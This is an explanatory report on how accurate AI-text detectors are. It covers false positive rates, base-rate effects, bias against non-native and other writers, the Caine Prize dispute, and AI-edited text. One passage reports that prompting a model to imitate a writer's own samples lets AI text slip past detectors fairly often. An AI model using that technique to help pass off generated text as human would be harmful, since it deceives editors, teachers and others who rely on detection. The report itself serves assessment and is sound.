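Detectors are less accurate on very short texts, so someone checking a two-sentence review should expect a much higher error rate than the headline figures. Jabarian and Imas found that, among human-written reviews of fewer than 50 words, Pangram flagged 1.9 percent of Amazon reviews and 2.5 percent of restaurant reviews as AI-written. GPTZero flagged about 3 percent of each.

### Newer models and imitated styles

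Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. Its human sample had 495 passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, with five from each of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For the AI sample, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. They also had each model write about the same topic from a plain prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog.

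| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Style-imitating AI passages missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Scientific style-imitating passages missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

These results suggest that detectors will almost certainly catch someone who types a simple request and submits the answer, but that someone who first pastes in five samples of their own writing has a fair chance of escaping, about one in four in science. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author. The technique takes no special software and very little effort, so a low false negative rate on ordinary AI text is a poor guide to how often detectors miss text from writers who want to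 avoid detection.

Some of the misses were texts that Pangram or GPTZero labeled a mixture of human and AI writing. Epoch AI counted this label as a failure because a model had written the whole passage. Counting it as a success lowers Pangram's miss rate for imitated styles from 10 to 6 percent and GPTZero's from 11 to 9 percent.

Originality.ai's false positives were concentrated in fiction, where it flagged 16 of 165 human passages. It did better in a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization. Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognized human texts in that test, while some other detectors got every one wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. Because detectors differ this much, a single accuracy figure for all of them would mean little. A journal that buys a detector needs figures for that product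 and version, preferably on the kind of writing it publishes.

### Manuscripts from before ChatGPT

Researchers can also check for false positives by running a detector on writing from before ChatGPT, when almost nobody could have used a language model. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) did this with submissions to its ten journals. Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* reports that the detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts submitted between January 2021 and September 2022 (0.22 percent). It also flagged 13 of 18,303 methods sections (0.07 percent) and 4 of 12,908 sets of reviewer comments (0.03 percent).

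Only seven of the 40 abstracts scored 0.9 or higher. If the journals had acted only on scores in that range, the false positive rate for abstracts would have been about 0.04 percent. The AACR sample is especially useful because it includes the ordinary manuscripts that editors have to judge, rather than passages by famous writers. Abstracts had about seven times the error rate of reviewer comments, even within one field and with one detector, so an editor who knew only the average error rate would underestimate the risk for abstracts.

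Wheeler recommends the same kind of check and cites an independent assessment in which Pangram flagged one of 800 human-written legal briefs. That rate is about 12 times the 1 in 10,000 that the company reports. But a single flag is weak evidence against the company's figure, because a detector with a 1 in 10,000 error rate would flag at least one of 800 human briefs about 8 percent of the time.

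Visokay and colleagues applied the method to the web, using pages from before 2022 to estimate false positives. An open version of Pangram produced fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu pages but more on .com pages. They therefore estimated error rates separately by language, type of site, length of text and other factors. After correcting for these errors, they estimated that about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Bestvater and colleagues had found 10 percent among English pages in a July crawl, without correcting for detector errors. The studies also sampled and selected pages differently, so the correction may explain only part of the gap.

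Testing a detector on old writing can't measure how often it misses AI text. It may also understate the false positive rate on today's human writing, if people have picked up phrases and habits from the AI text they read. Desai and colleagues found a possible sign of this when Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.01 percent of their trusted human texts but 0.5 percent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labeled human. It is unclear how many of these flags were wrong, because nobody could confirm who wrote the articles, and Pangram may have missed some AI text. As AI use spreads, it will become harder to collect new writing that is certainly human.

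### What zero errors can show

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. Suppose its true rate is p. If the n human passages are independent, the chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A detector could wrongly flag about 0.6 percent of human texts and still have a one in twenty chance of making no errors on Epoch AI's 495 passages.

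Even the upper limit of 0.6 percent may be too low because Epoch AI took five passages from each author. If a detector misjudges one passage by a writer with an unusual style, it will probably misjudge others by the same writer. In the extreme case, an author's five passages always get the same verdict, so the test has only 99 independent observations and the upper limit rises to about 3 percent. The right limit is probably between the two.

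Larger samples put much tighter limits on the error rate. Pangram made no errors on the 9,687 human texts that Desai and colleagues used, which implies a rate below about 0.03 percent for writing of that kind. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent texts, even with no errors. Extremely low error rates are therefore hard to verify, particularly for a small group of writers or an unusual genre.

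### Test texts in the training data

As Bender pointed out, a detector's developers may have trained it on the same texts they later used to test it. It would then do well on famous novels and old news articles, but worse on an essay a student wrote yesterday. This problem mostly concerns human texts, since researchers usually generate new AI passages for each test, and the detector can't have seen those in training.

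Jabarian and Imas drew their human passages from public datasets, including Amazon and Yelp reviews and novels from Project Gutenberg. Pangram's 2024 training pool contained 15 million reviews and 7 million books, so some overlap is quite possible. GPTZero says it trains on data from each of the benchmark's domains but has not explicitly trained on this dataset. Pangram warns that public benchmarks "can be trivially trained on" after their release. Epoch AI's sample may also overlap with training data, because its authors are well known and their work was already freely available.

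*Scanning for Pangram errors* describes a test on books that Pangram could not have memorized. The organizer of a romance-book community bought 45 old books with no digital edition and scanned them. Pangram divided the 2.9 million words into 8,029 segments and labeled one as AI and three as AI-assisted. The organizer traced the flags to spurious tables that the text-recognition software, itself an AI system, had generated on blank pages. Pangram apparently produced no false positives on the books' actual text. Whitcomb's test with unpublished novels had the same result.

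The false positive rate was also low on the AACR manuscripts, even though many of them had probably never been public in the form that the editors received. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 200 stories that people or models had written after the detectors' training ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percent lower than on the older fiction.

These checks make it unlikely that memorization explains most of Pangram's success on human writing. They don't rule out a higher error rate on texts very different from anything in its training data, such as the Enron emails or a genre its developers overlooked.

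### How many flags are right

The false positive rate is not the chance that a flagged text is human. The share of flags that are right also depends on the base rate and the false negative rate:

share of flags that are right = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Here b is the base rate, m the false negative rate and f the false positive rate.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, and AI wrote 200 of them. A detector with a false negative rate of 10 percent catches 180 of those 200. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags eight of the 800 human manuscripts, so 180 of its 188 flags, or about 96 percent, are correct.

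Now suppose that AI wrote only 20 of the manuscripts. The same detector catches 18 and wrongly flags about 10 of the 980 human ones, so only about 65 percent of its flags are right. The chance that a flag is wrong is therefore about 35 percent, which is easy to confuse with the 1 percent false positive rate. With a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, the journal could expect about one false flag in every ten batches of this size, and over 99 percent of the flags would be right.

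The next table shows the effect of different false positive rates, keeping the false negative rate at 10 percent.

| False positive rate | Flags that are right if 20% of texts are AI-written | Flags that are right if 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 65% |
| 0.6% (upper limit from 0 errors in 495) | 97% | 75% |
| 0.22% (AACR abstracts) | 99% | 89% |
| 0.01% | Over 99.9% | Over 99% |

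The differences between detectors matter most when AI text is rare. In 2024, Emi and Spero measured a false positive rate of 9.24 percent for Originality.ai and noted that most of its flags would be wrong in a pool of mainly human text. At that rate, in the example with 20 AI manuscripts, a detector would wrongly flag about 91 human authors' manuscripts and correctly flag 18 AI ones. Later versions did better in tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI, but institutions may still be using older or weaker tools.

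The relevant base rate is the share of AI-written texts among those that somebody checks. It may be low if an editor scans every submission. If the editor scans only manuscripts with invented references or a leftover chatbot reply, it is probably much higher, and the same detector score is stronger evidence that AI wrote the text.

The chance of a false flag also grows with repeated scanning. If errors are independent, a student who writes 40 essays without AI has about a 33 percent chance of at least one false flag at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and about a 0.4 percent chance at a rate of 0.01 percent. If the detector tends to misclassify that student's style, the errors won't be independent, and the student could be flagged repeatedly.

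A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent detectors with false positive rates of 1 percent would both flag only 1 in 10,000 human texts. If each misses 10 percent of AI text, requiring both to agree would still catch 81 percent. But commercial products may share training data or methods, and a second flag adds little evidence when two detectors tend to make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues did not count Pangram's commercial and open models as separate evidence because their errors were too closely related, and paired the open model with Binoculars instead.

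## Are detectors biased against non-native writers?

A detector can have a low false positive rate on average but a high one for a particular group of writers. Most of the concern has been about people who write English as a second language, because researchers found in 2023 that popular detectors flagged most of their essays as AI-written. Later tests suggest that the bias depends heavily on the detector and the language, and that the best commercial products now make few such errors, though there is still little independent evidence on those products. The debate has also spread from students to prize-winning African and Caribbean authors.

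### The 2023 Stanford study

In July 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University published *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, which tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5.1 percent of the American ones, as Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický recount in *Different Time, Different Language* (2026). Even the best detector flagged 48 percent of the TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

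The Stanford team blamed predictable wording. Many detectors of the time relied on perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds text easier to predict, so they tended to classify predictable text as AI. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* explains that someone writing carefully in a second language uses a narrower range of words and sentence patterns. A learner might write "very important" four times where a native speaker would vary the phrase, and a language model can easily predict the repetition. When Al Ali and colleagues scored the same essays with a small Llama model, perplexity was about 12 for a typical TOEFL essay and about 20 for a typical American one.

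The researchers also rewrote the TOEFL essays with more elaborate vocabulary. The average share flagged then fell from 61.3 to 11.6 percent, according to GradPilot's *AI detector false positive rates compared*, a post on a commercial blog. Vocabulary therefore seems to explain much of the original result.

The 61 percent figure comes from only 91 essays, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is small next to a gap of 56 points. A bigger weakness is that the Chinese exam candidates and American 13-year-olds differed in age, schooling and task as well as in first language. Young teenagers also make spelling mistakes, which language models rate as improbable, so their essays look more human. The essays were also short, and detectors are less reliable on short texts. The study showed that those seven detectors were unsafe to use on TOEFL essays, but it couldn't show how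 much of the gap came from writing in a second language.

People still cite Stanford's 61 percent figure as if it described current products. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, uses it to argue that universities are relying on biased tools. Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) cites the Stanford work as evidence that detectors are biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. Chakrabarty replies that the finding might have been true in 2023 but is "ludicrous" as a claim about detectors in 2026. The Stanford team did not test Pangram, which launched later.

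### The same manuscript before and after editing

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided the problem of mismatched groups by comparing each manuscript with an edited version of itself. They used 135,389 documents, mostly academic papers and application essays, that non-native English speakers had sent to the editing company Wordvice between 2018 and 2025. Native speakers had corrected the grammar, word choice and phrasing while keeping the meaning, and company policy banned AI rewriting. If a detector penalizes non-native style, it should give the edited version a lower score than the original.

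Park and colleagues ran 13 openly available detectors on both versions. They counted every flag on the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022 as a false positive, because the documents' writers could hardly have used ChatGPT. The table shows eight of the detectors.

| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93% | 94% |
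| RADAR | 76% | 70% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25% | 30% |
| MAGE | 22% | 9% |
| LastDE+ | 20% | 26% |
| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The same edits made manuscripts score as more human on MAGE and more like AI on Fast-DetectGPT, so a non-native author who paid for editing would have reduced the risk of being flagged by MAGE but increased it with Fast-DetectGPT. Heavier editing usually changed scores more. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4 percent of the variation in score changes, and scores shifted enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors.

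The absolute rates in the table are much less informative than the changes. Park and colleagues rescaled each detector's output and applied an untuned cut-off of 0.5 to all of them. For Fast-DetectGPT, this corresponds to a raw score of 0, which is roughly where Bao and colleagues found that human text lies, so a high false positive rate was almost inevitable. Log-rank flagged everything, which suggests a badly placed cut-off rather than bias. The near-zero rate for Binoculars is also doubtful. In the paper's formula a high ratio indicates AI, but Hans and colleagues use a low ratio to indicate it, so the result holds only if Park and colleagues inverted the ratio first. Some rates also differ between the paper's tables, with RADAR at 76 percent in one and 88 percent in another.

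The direction of each change is more reliable, because an edit that raises a score raises it wherever the cut-off lies. These changes show that language editing alone can affect a detector's verdict, but not that non-native authors fare worse than native ones, because the sample had no native authors. Park and colleagues also didn't test any of the leading commercial detectors. Jeong works for Wordvice, which sells the kind of editing under study.

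### Learners of Czech

If predictable wording causes the bias, the bias should disappear where non-native writing is less predictable than native writing. Al Ali and colleagues found such a case in Czech when they compared 450 essays by people who had studied the language for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by native schoolchildren. Perplexity was about 32 for a typical learner's essay and 24 for a typical native one, the reverse of the English pattern.

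Al Ali and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. A limited vocabulary makes a learner's text more predictable, but grammar mistakes make it less predictable. Czech words take many different endings, so learners have more chances to make mistakes. The more proficient learners wrote more predictable Czech. A perplexity-based detector may therefore be fairly unlikely to flag learners who have a small vocabulary and make many mistakes, but more likely to flag those who no longer make the mistakes and still use simple words.

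Al Ali and colleagues then tested three detectors on the Czech essays and found no consistent bias against non-native writers. The commercial product Plagramme wrongly flagged two of 100 learners' essays and one of 100 by native schoolchildren. With so few essays, the test could have missed a gap of several percentage points. A neural classifier the researchers trained themselves wrongly flagged 33 percent of the learners' essays and 38 percent of those by native writers, error rates that would make it unusable in a school.

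An earlier version of that classifier had seemed strongly biased, flagging 48 percent of the learners' essays but only 28 percent of the native speakers' essays. Al Ali and colleagues then noticed that the native speakers' essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the share of native speakers' essays flagged rose to 58 percent. Anyone who compares two collections of essays could make the same mistake, since collections often differ in how they were typed, scanned or stored.

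### School essays, dialects and autistic writers

Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open detectors on a wider range of groups in *BAID*, a benchmark for bias in detectors. One part uses American school essays with records of each student's background, including about 4,000 essays by English learners and 4,000 by other students. Desklib, the most accurate detector, wrongly flagged 23 percent of the learners' essays and 15 percent of the others. RADAR wrongly flagged 37 and 35 percent. The other two flagged more than three quarters of the essays in both groups, so any gap between the groups hardly matters.

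These rates come from the paper's loosely defined "recall" figures, which appear to give the share of human texts that a detector recognizes as human. If so, Desklib was biased against English learners, since an eight-point gap is far too large to be chance in samples of this size. The gap was much smaller than the one in the Stanford study, where the two groups were less alike.

Desklib flagged 13 percent of essays by Black students and 14 percent of those by white students. The gap between dialects was larger. Desklib flagged 80 percent of social media messages in African American Vernacular English and 65 percent of those in Standard American English, while RADAR flagged 48 and 28 percent. The messages came from different collections and were very short, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. Basu and colleagues work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers its own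 AI detection.

Autistic people have also reported that readers and detectors mistake their writing for AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and others from general forums on similar personal subjects. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9 percent of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5 percent of the rest. Posts in the autism forums were shorter on average, which could have explained the gap, so Chambers and Kelley cut longer posts to their first 300 words and repeated the test. The detector still flagged a larger share of the autism forum posts, 1.7 percent against 1.2 percent.

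Predictable wording doesn't explain this gap, because perplexity was about the same in both groups or slightly higher in the autism forums. Chambers and Kelley inferred autism from where people posted, so some people may be in the wrong group. Some posts date from as late as 2024, so AI may have written a few of the flagged ones. The kind of text also matters far more than the group here. A version of the same OpenAI detector flagged 93 percent of the original manuscripts in Park and colleagues' study.

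### Commercial detectors on second-language writing

Universities and publishers mostly buy commercial detectors, so results for open detectors may not apply to the tools they use. The two most direct comparisons use the old TOEFL essays. Al Ali and colleagues found that Plagramme flagged 23.1 percent of these essays and none of the 88 American ones. The TOEFL rate is less than half that of the best detector in 2023, but the gap between the two groups is still large. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so making a detector less dependent on predictable wording may not remove the bias. According to GradPilot, Pangram reports no false positives on the same TOEFL essays.

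Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, but its false positive rate on such writing could still be about 3 percent, and it may have trained on the essays, which have been public since 2023. GradPilot also gives the company's own false positive rate for four collections of second-language writing, which is about 0.032 percent, or one text in 3,000. Pangram's overall rate, as cited by Ronacher, is 0.0041 percent. If the two figures are comparable, second-language writers are about eight times as likely as average to be falsely flagged. But the figures may come from different versions of the detector, and even the higher one is about 1/2,000 of the average rate in the Stanford study.

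Pangram says it flagged none of 25,996 human-written student essays. If that is correct, it would rule out a false positive rate much above 0.01 percent for students like those in the sample. But if one essay in ten came from a second-language writer, the rate for that group could still be as high as about 0.12 percent. Like the company's other figures, this result comes from its own test of its product.

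Researchers at the Free University of Brussels offer more independent support. According to BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026), they found no cases in which Pangram or two other detectors misjudged English writing by non-native speakers. They still recommend using such tools only as a first flag for further investigation. The BBC article doesn't give the number of texts tested, so readers can't tell how high the true error rate could be. Do mentions another test in which a detector found no signs of AI in 160 genuine student assignments, but with a sample that size the true error rate could still be nearly 2 percent.

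Results for Turnitin, whose software many universities already use to find plagiarism, are less reassuring. Chambers and Kelley report that Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. But KU Leuven in Belgium keeps Turnitin's AI detection switched off. Lelong's *AI-detectie is niet waterdicht, toch bloeit de sector* quotes a spokesperson who said the university's own analysis had found it too unreliable, for example with non-native speakers. Vanderbilt University in the United States switched it off because of the number of errors it expected. Do recounts that Turnitin had reported a false positive rate of about 1 percent, from which Vanderbilt calculated that about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted in a year would have been falsely flagged.

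A university with many international students therefore can't assume that the Stanford result or Pangram's applies to its own detector. It could test the detector on essays its students wrote before ChatGPT and compare the false positive rates by first language. If the detector's true false positive rate is 0.1 percent, the university would need several thousand essays from each group to notice even a threefold difference.

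### Unequal errors, unequal use and unequal suspicion

A detector may flag non-native writers more often even if it is no more likely to misjudge them. Suppose 1,000 native and 1,000 non-native students each submit an essay, and AI wrote 10 percent of the native students' essays and 30 percent of the non-native students'. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent for both groups would flag 99 native students and 277 non-native ones. A student who wrote their own essay would have a 1 percent chance of being flagged in either group.

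The shares in this example are invented, but second-language writers do have an extra reason to use AI, since it can help them with their English. According to Chambers and Kelley, OpenAI has cited concern about stigmatizing these users as a reason for not releasing new detection tools. To measure unequal errors, researchers need texts they know humans wrote, not just a count of flags or disciplinary cases.

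The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes how an instructor named Hahn noticed over a semester that Turnitin was much more likely to flag international students. That pattern could have reflected either more errors or more AI use. Hahn had better evidence of errors in individual cases. One student immediately produced drafts and highlighted readings, and Hahn had worked with another on the outline and drafts of a paper that Turnitin flagged most of. These cases show that Turnitin wrongly flagged some international students, but not how its error rate for them compared with the rate for other students.

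People can also treat groups unequally when they decide whom to check and whom to believe. Suppose a lecturer scans every essay by an international student but only one in five of the rest, using a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent. Among 1,000 honest students in each group, the detector will wrongly flag about ten international students and two others. Better training data could reduce a detector's unequal errors, but would not change whom the lecturer chooses to scan.

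In a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10 percent of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers said this. The survey relies on the teenagers' own accounts and doesn't separate accusations prompted by a detector from those prompted by a teacher's hunch. But Basu and colleagues did not find higher error rates on Black students' essays, so teachers' suspicions may explain part of the difference.

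In Britain, the student complaints body OIA published four case summaries about alleged AI misconduct in July 2025. HEPI notes that three involved international or second-language students, and that the OIA fully or partly upheld three of the complaints. The cases show that some universities handled accusations badly, but four cases selected for publication can't establish how often universities wrongly accuse such students.

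### The Caine Prize dispute

The dispute over Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza's 2026 Caine Prize, which prompted Bender's essay, involved claims about both detector errors and human suspicion. Within days of his win in October for "The Blue Fighter", Vauhini Vara reported in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had rated the story as entirely AI-generated, apart from an excerpt from another author's poem. Vara, who also relied on her own reading, told the BBC that the story had many metaphors and many "not this but that" sentences, which she considers common in AI text. *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) covered Kundizeza's response.

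Kundizeza denied using AI. He said he had a documented history of how the story developed, and parts of it came from his own life. His father, like the one in the story, was an accountant who gave up the job to grow tomatoes. When Vara pointed out how different the story was from one he had published in 2021, he answered that writers can change style and improve over five years. He also told the Associated Press that AI was biased against people like him.

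Wale Lawal, the Nigerian founder of the magazine *The Republic*, called the *Atlantic* article racist, and the Nigerian publisher Modupe Daramola said that AI allegations were targeting Black and African writers. NPR notes that all the authors facing such allegations over literary awards in 2026 were nonwhite.

Defenders of the detector replied with tests on older fiction. Vara said that Pangram rated every earlier Caine-winning story she tested as fully human, along with Kundizeza's story from 2021. Chakrabarty got the same result for that story and for another that Kundizeza published in 2018, and argues that a racist detector would flag most African books. Similar evidence comes from the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which has regional winners from places including Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Kejera reports that someone ran all the winning stories since 2012 through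 Pangram, which flagged three, and objects that nobody had asked the writers' permission.

These results are strong evidence that Pangram doesn't generally mistake African or Caribbean literary prose for AI, but they can't rule out a moderately higher error rate. Even if Vara had tested 25 stories, the absence of flags would be compatible with a false positive rate of about 11 percent. Pangram may also have trained on some of these stories, and its error rate may be higher on newer human fiction. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, said that Pangram was "not yet tested". That is wrong in general, but Pangram has had little testing on recent African fiction.

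The tests also can't settle the charge of racism, because much of it concerns how people choose to use detectors. Anyone who scans the winners of a prize for African writing will mostly accuse African writers, however accurate the detector is. To find out whether Black authors face more suspicion, one would need to know which prizes journalists scan, which scores they publish and how long they give an author to respond. Wakatama said she first heard of the allegation on a Friday, and the article appeared that Sunday.

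The Caine Prize trustees announced on November 11 that the award stands. Their review included interviews with Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of his drafts. Before the final submission, Kundizeza had produced four Word documents, which recorded up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence that he had used generative AI to produce the story.

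## Edited, mixed and disguised text

The error rates so far come mostly from texts that a person or a model wrote alone, but many people use AI to change something they have already written. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two thirds of writing requests asked the model to edit, translate, critique or otherwise work on the user's own text. Other people run AI text through a tool that disguises its origin. Detectors make more mistakes on both kinds of text, and people may not agree on what counts as a mistake when the text is edited.

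### The same flag under two rules

Scientific conferences have adopted two main rules for peer reviewers. One bans language models, while the other lets reviewers use them to polish reviews they wrote themselves. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors could enforce either rule. They took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had several models improve the grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the content. The table shows how Pangram and GPTZero labeled the polished reviews.

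| Label | Pangram | GPTZero | If the rule bans all AI | If the rule permits polishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.1% | 3.4% | Correct flag | False accusation |
| Mixed | 22.2% | 86.1% | Correct flag | No violation |
| Human | 74.7% | 10.5% | Missed violation | No violation |

Under a ban on AI polishing, GPTZero would catch about nine in ten polished reviews and Pangram only one in four. If the rule permits polishing, Pangram's misses no longer matter, but each detector would wrongly flag about 3 percent of the reviewers who followed the rule.

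Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3 percent error rate would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations at NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference with more than 75,000 reviews. That figure assumes every reviewer used AI to polish their reviews. If one in five did, the number would be about 450, still far too many for misconduct charges.

When reviewers give the model the paper under review, set a generous word limit or don't tell it to preserve the content, it sometimes adds points of its own, so some reviewers may break a polishing-only rule without meaning to. Pangram labeled around 20 percent of the reviews produced from such requests as AI. In another test, models expanded short lists of a reviewer's main points to about four times their length, and Pangram labeled 92.6 percent of the results as AI. Saha and colleagues doubt Pangram's claim that 21 percent of the reviews at another conference, ICLR 2026,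 were fully AI-generated, because many may have started with a human's judgments.

### Rewritten abstracts

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, report much higher flag rates for what they call light editing. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to produce three new versions of each: a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite with the full article as context, and a new abstract based on the article alone. The table shows the share of each version that scored at least 0.5 on each detector.

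| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Rewritten with the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Newly written from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Pangram flags 64.4 percent of the texts in the second row. If a journal bans AI text, these are correct detections and the detector misses the other 35.6 percent, but they are false positives if the journal allows authors to have a model rewrite their abstracts.

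Karr and colleagues treat the second row as a stand-in for permitted language help, but the model was told to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, and was not limited to grammar. Many journals would regard the result as rewriting, so the table doesn't show how risky it is for an author to have a model correct a few articles and commas. The difference in instructions probably explains much of the gap between these rates and the 3 percent for polished reviews. Karr and colleagues also used a numerical cut-off, which may have flagged texts that Pangram would label AI-assisted rather than AI-generated.

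The recent published abstracts are harder to interpret because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 2.1 percent of those in chemistry and 26.6 percent of those in theology. Karr and colleagues suggest that the detectors behave unevenly across fields, noting that abstracts with long and academic words tend to score higher. But neither detector flagged any of the 306 older abstracts, including 74 in theology, so AI use by recent authors is a likelier explanation for most of the flags.

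### Detectors that grade editing

A detector that reports the degree of editing would let an institution set its own limit on AI editing. To build one, called EditLens, Thai and colleagues had AI models edit human texts using 303 different instructions, from fixing mistakes to making a passage more descriptive. They measured how much each edited text differed from its original, then trained a model to estimate that difference from the edited text alone. An older version of Pangram gave nearly all texts a score close to 0 or 1, whereas EditLens scores rose gradually with heavier polishing.

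EditLens was 94.0 percent accurate when any AI editing counted as AI, and a variant was 96.4 percent accurate when only fully generated text counted. The older Pangram was 80.7 and 92.3 percent accurate, respectively. Pangram employees led the work, and the company based Pangram 3.0 on EditLens, which is the version that Saha and colleagues tested on peer reviews. Even at 96.4 percent accuracy, about one verdict in 28 is wrong, so the score is better used to pick texts for closer review than to punish their writers.

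*MixDetect* estimates two quantities for each word: the chance that AI edited it, and how large the change was if so. Averaged over a text, these give the scope and intensity of the editing, whose product is the overall amount:

amount of editing = scope × intensity

Light changes to 80 percent of the words (intensity 0.1) and heavy changes to 10 percent (intensity 0.8) both give a product of 0.08, but can be distinguished by looking at the share of words changed and the intensity separately. When users asked for more polishing, models mostly changed more words rather than changing each word more. Ordinary human editing hardly affected the estimate, although professional human editing had shifted the scores of several open detectors in the test by Park and colleagues.

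Models can leave traces in text they edit even when they preserve the author's argument. Shan and colleagues found that "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human writing, and "consequently" about 21 times. A detector can pick up such words, but they don't show who devised the argument.

Some editors care more about the argument than the wording. In August 2026, Pangram rated a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100 percent AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." The newspaper's opinion editor defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to introduce a detector that tries to identify who came up with a text's ideas. The detector reduces the text to an outline of its claims or events and judges only that.

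IdeaLens flagged 0.5 percent of human-written essays that a model had lightly corrected, while Pangram 4 flagged 54.6 percent. After a full rewrite that kept the content, IdeaLens flagged 2.6 percent and Pangram 4 flagged 94.3 percent. Rajendhran and colleagues also tried the reverse, asking 17 computer scientists to write 50 stories from AI-generated outlines. IdeaLens flagged 68 percent of these stories, and Pangram flagged 8 percent.

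Pangram's own figures look very different. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the company found that its detector labeled only 0.01 percent of AI-polished student writing as fully AI. Much of the gap probably comes from how the labels were counted, since Rajendhran and colleagues had to reduce Pangram's three categories to two, and the company's figure leaves out texts labeled AI-assisted. A university that treats every label other than "human" as a violation could therefore accuse many students whose texts the company counts as correctly judged.

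IdeaLens doesn't establish who had an idea either. Its training labels came from Pangram, on the assumption that texts with AI wording also had AI ideas. It gave a 98.3 percent probability that the ideas in Druckenmiller's op-ed were AI-generated, but Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't direct evidence of how the piece was written. Chat logs or drafts would provide direct evidence.

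### A flagged section of an unflagged essay

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (July 2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer described being accused of using AI in a year-old post about writers he admires. The accuser had run a section of about 300 words on Ta-Nehisi Coates through Pangram, which rated it 100 percent AI with high confidence. DeBoer, who says he never uses AI to write or edit, got the same result. When he submitted the whole post, about 5,000 words, Pangram rated it 100 percent human, also with high confidence. When he split the flagged section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those as human too.

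At least one of these verdicts must be wrong, whoever wrote the section. Pangram's percentage estimates how much of a text AI wrote, though many people read it as the probability that AI wrote the text. If the detector had averaged its verdicts, a flagged 300-word section would have made the essay about 6 percent AI. It reported 0 percent, so its verdict on the section must have changed when the section was part of the essay.

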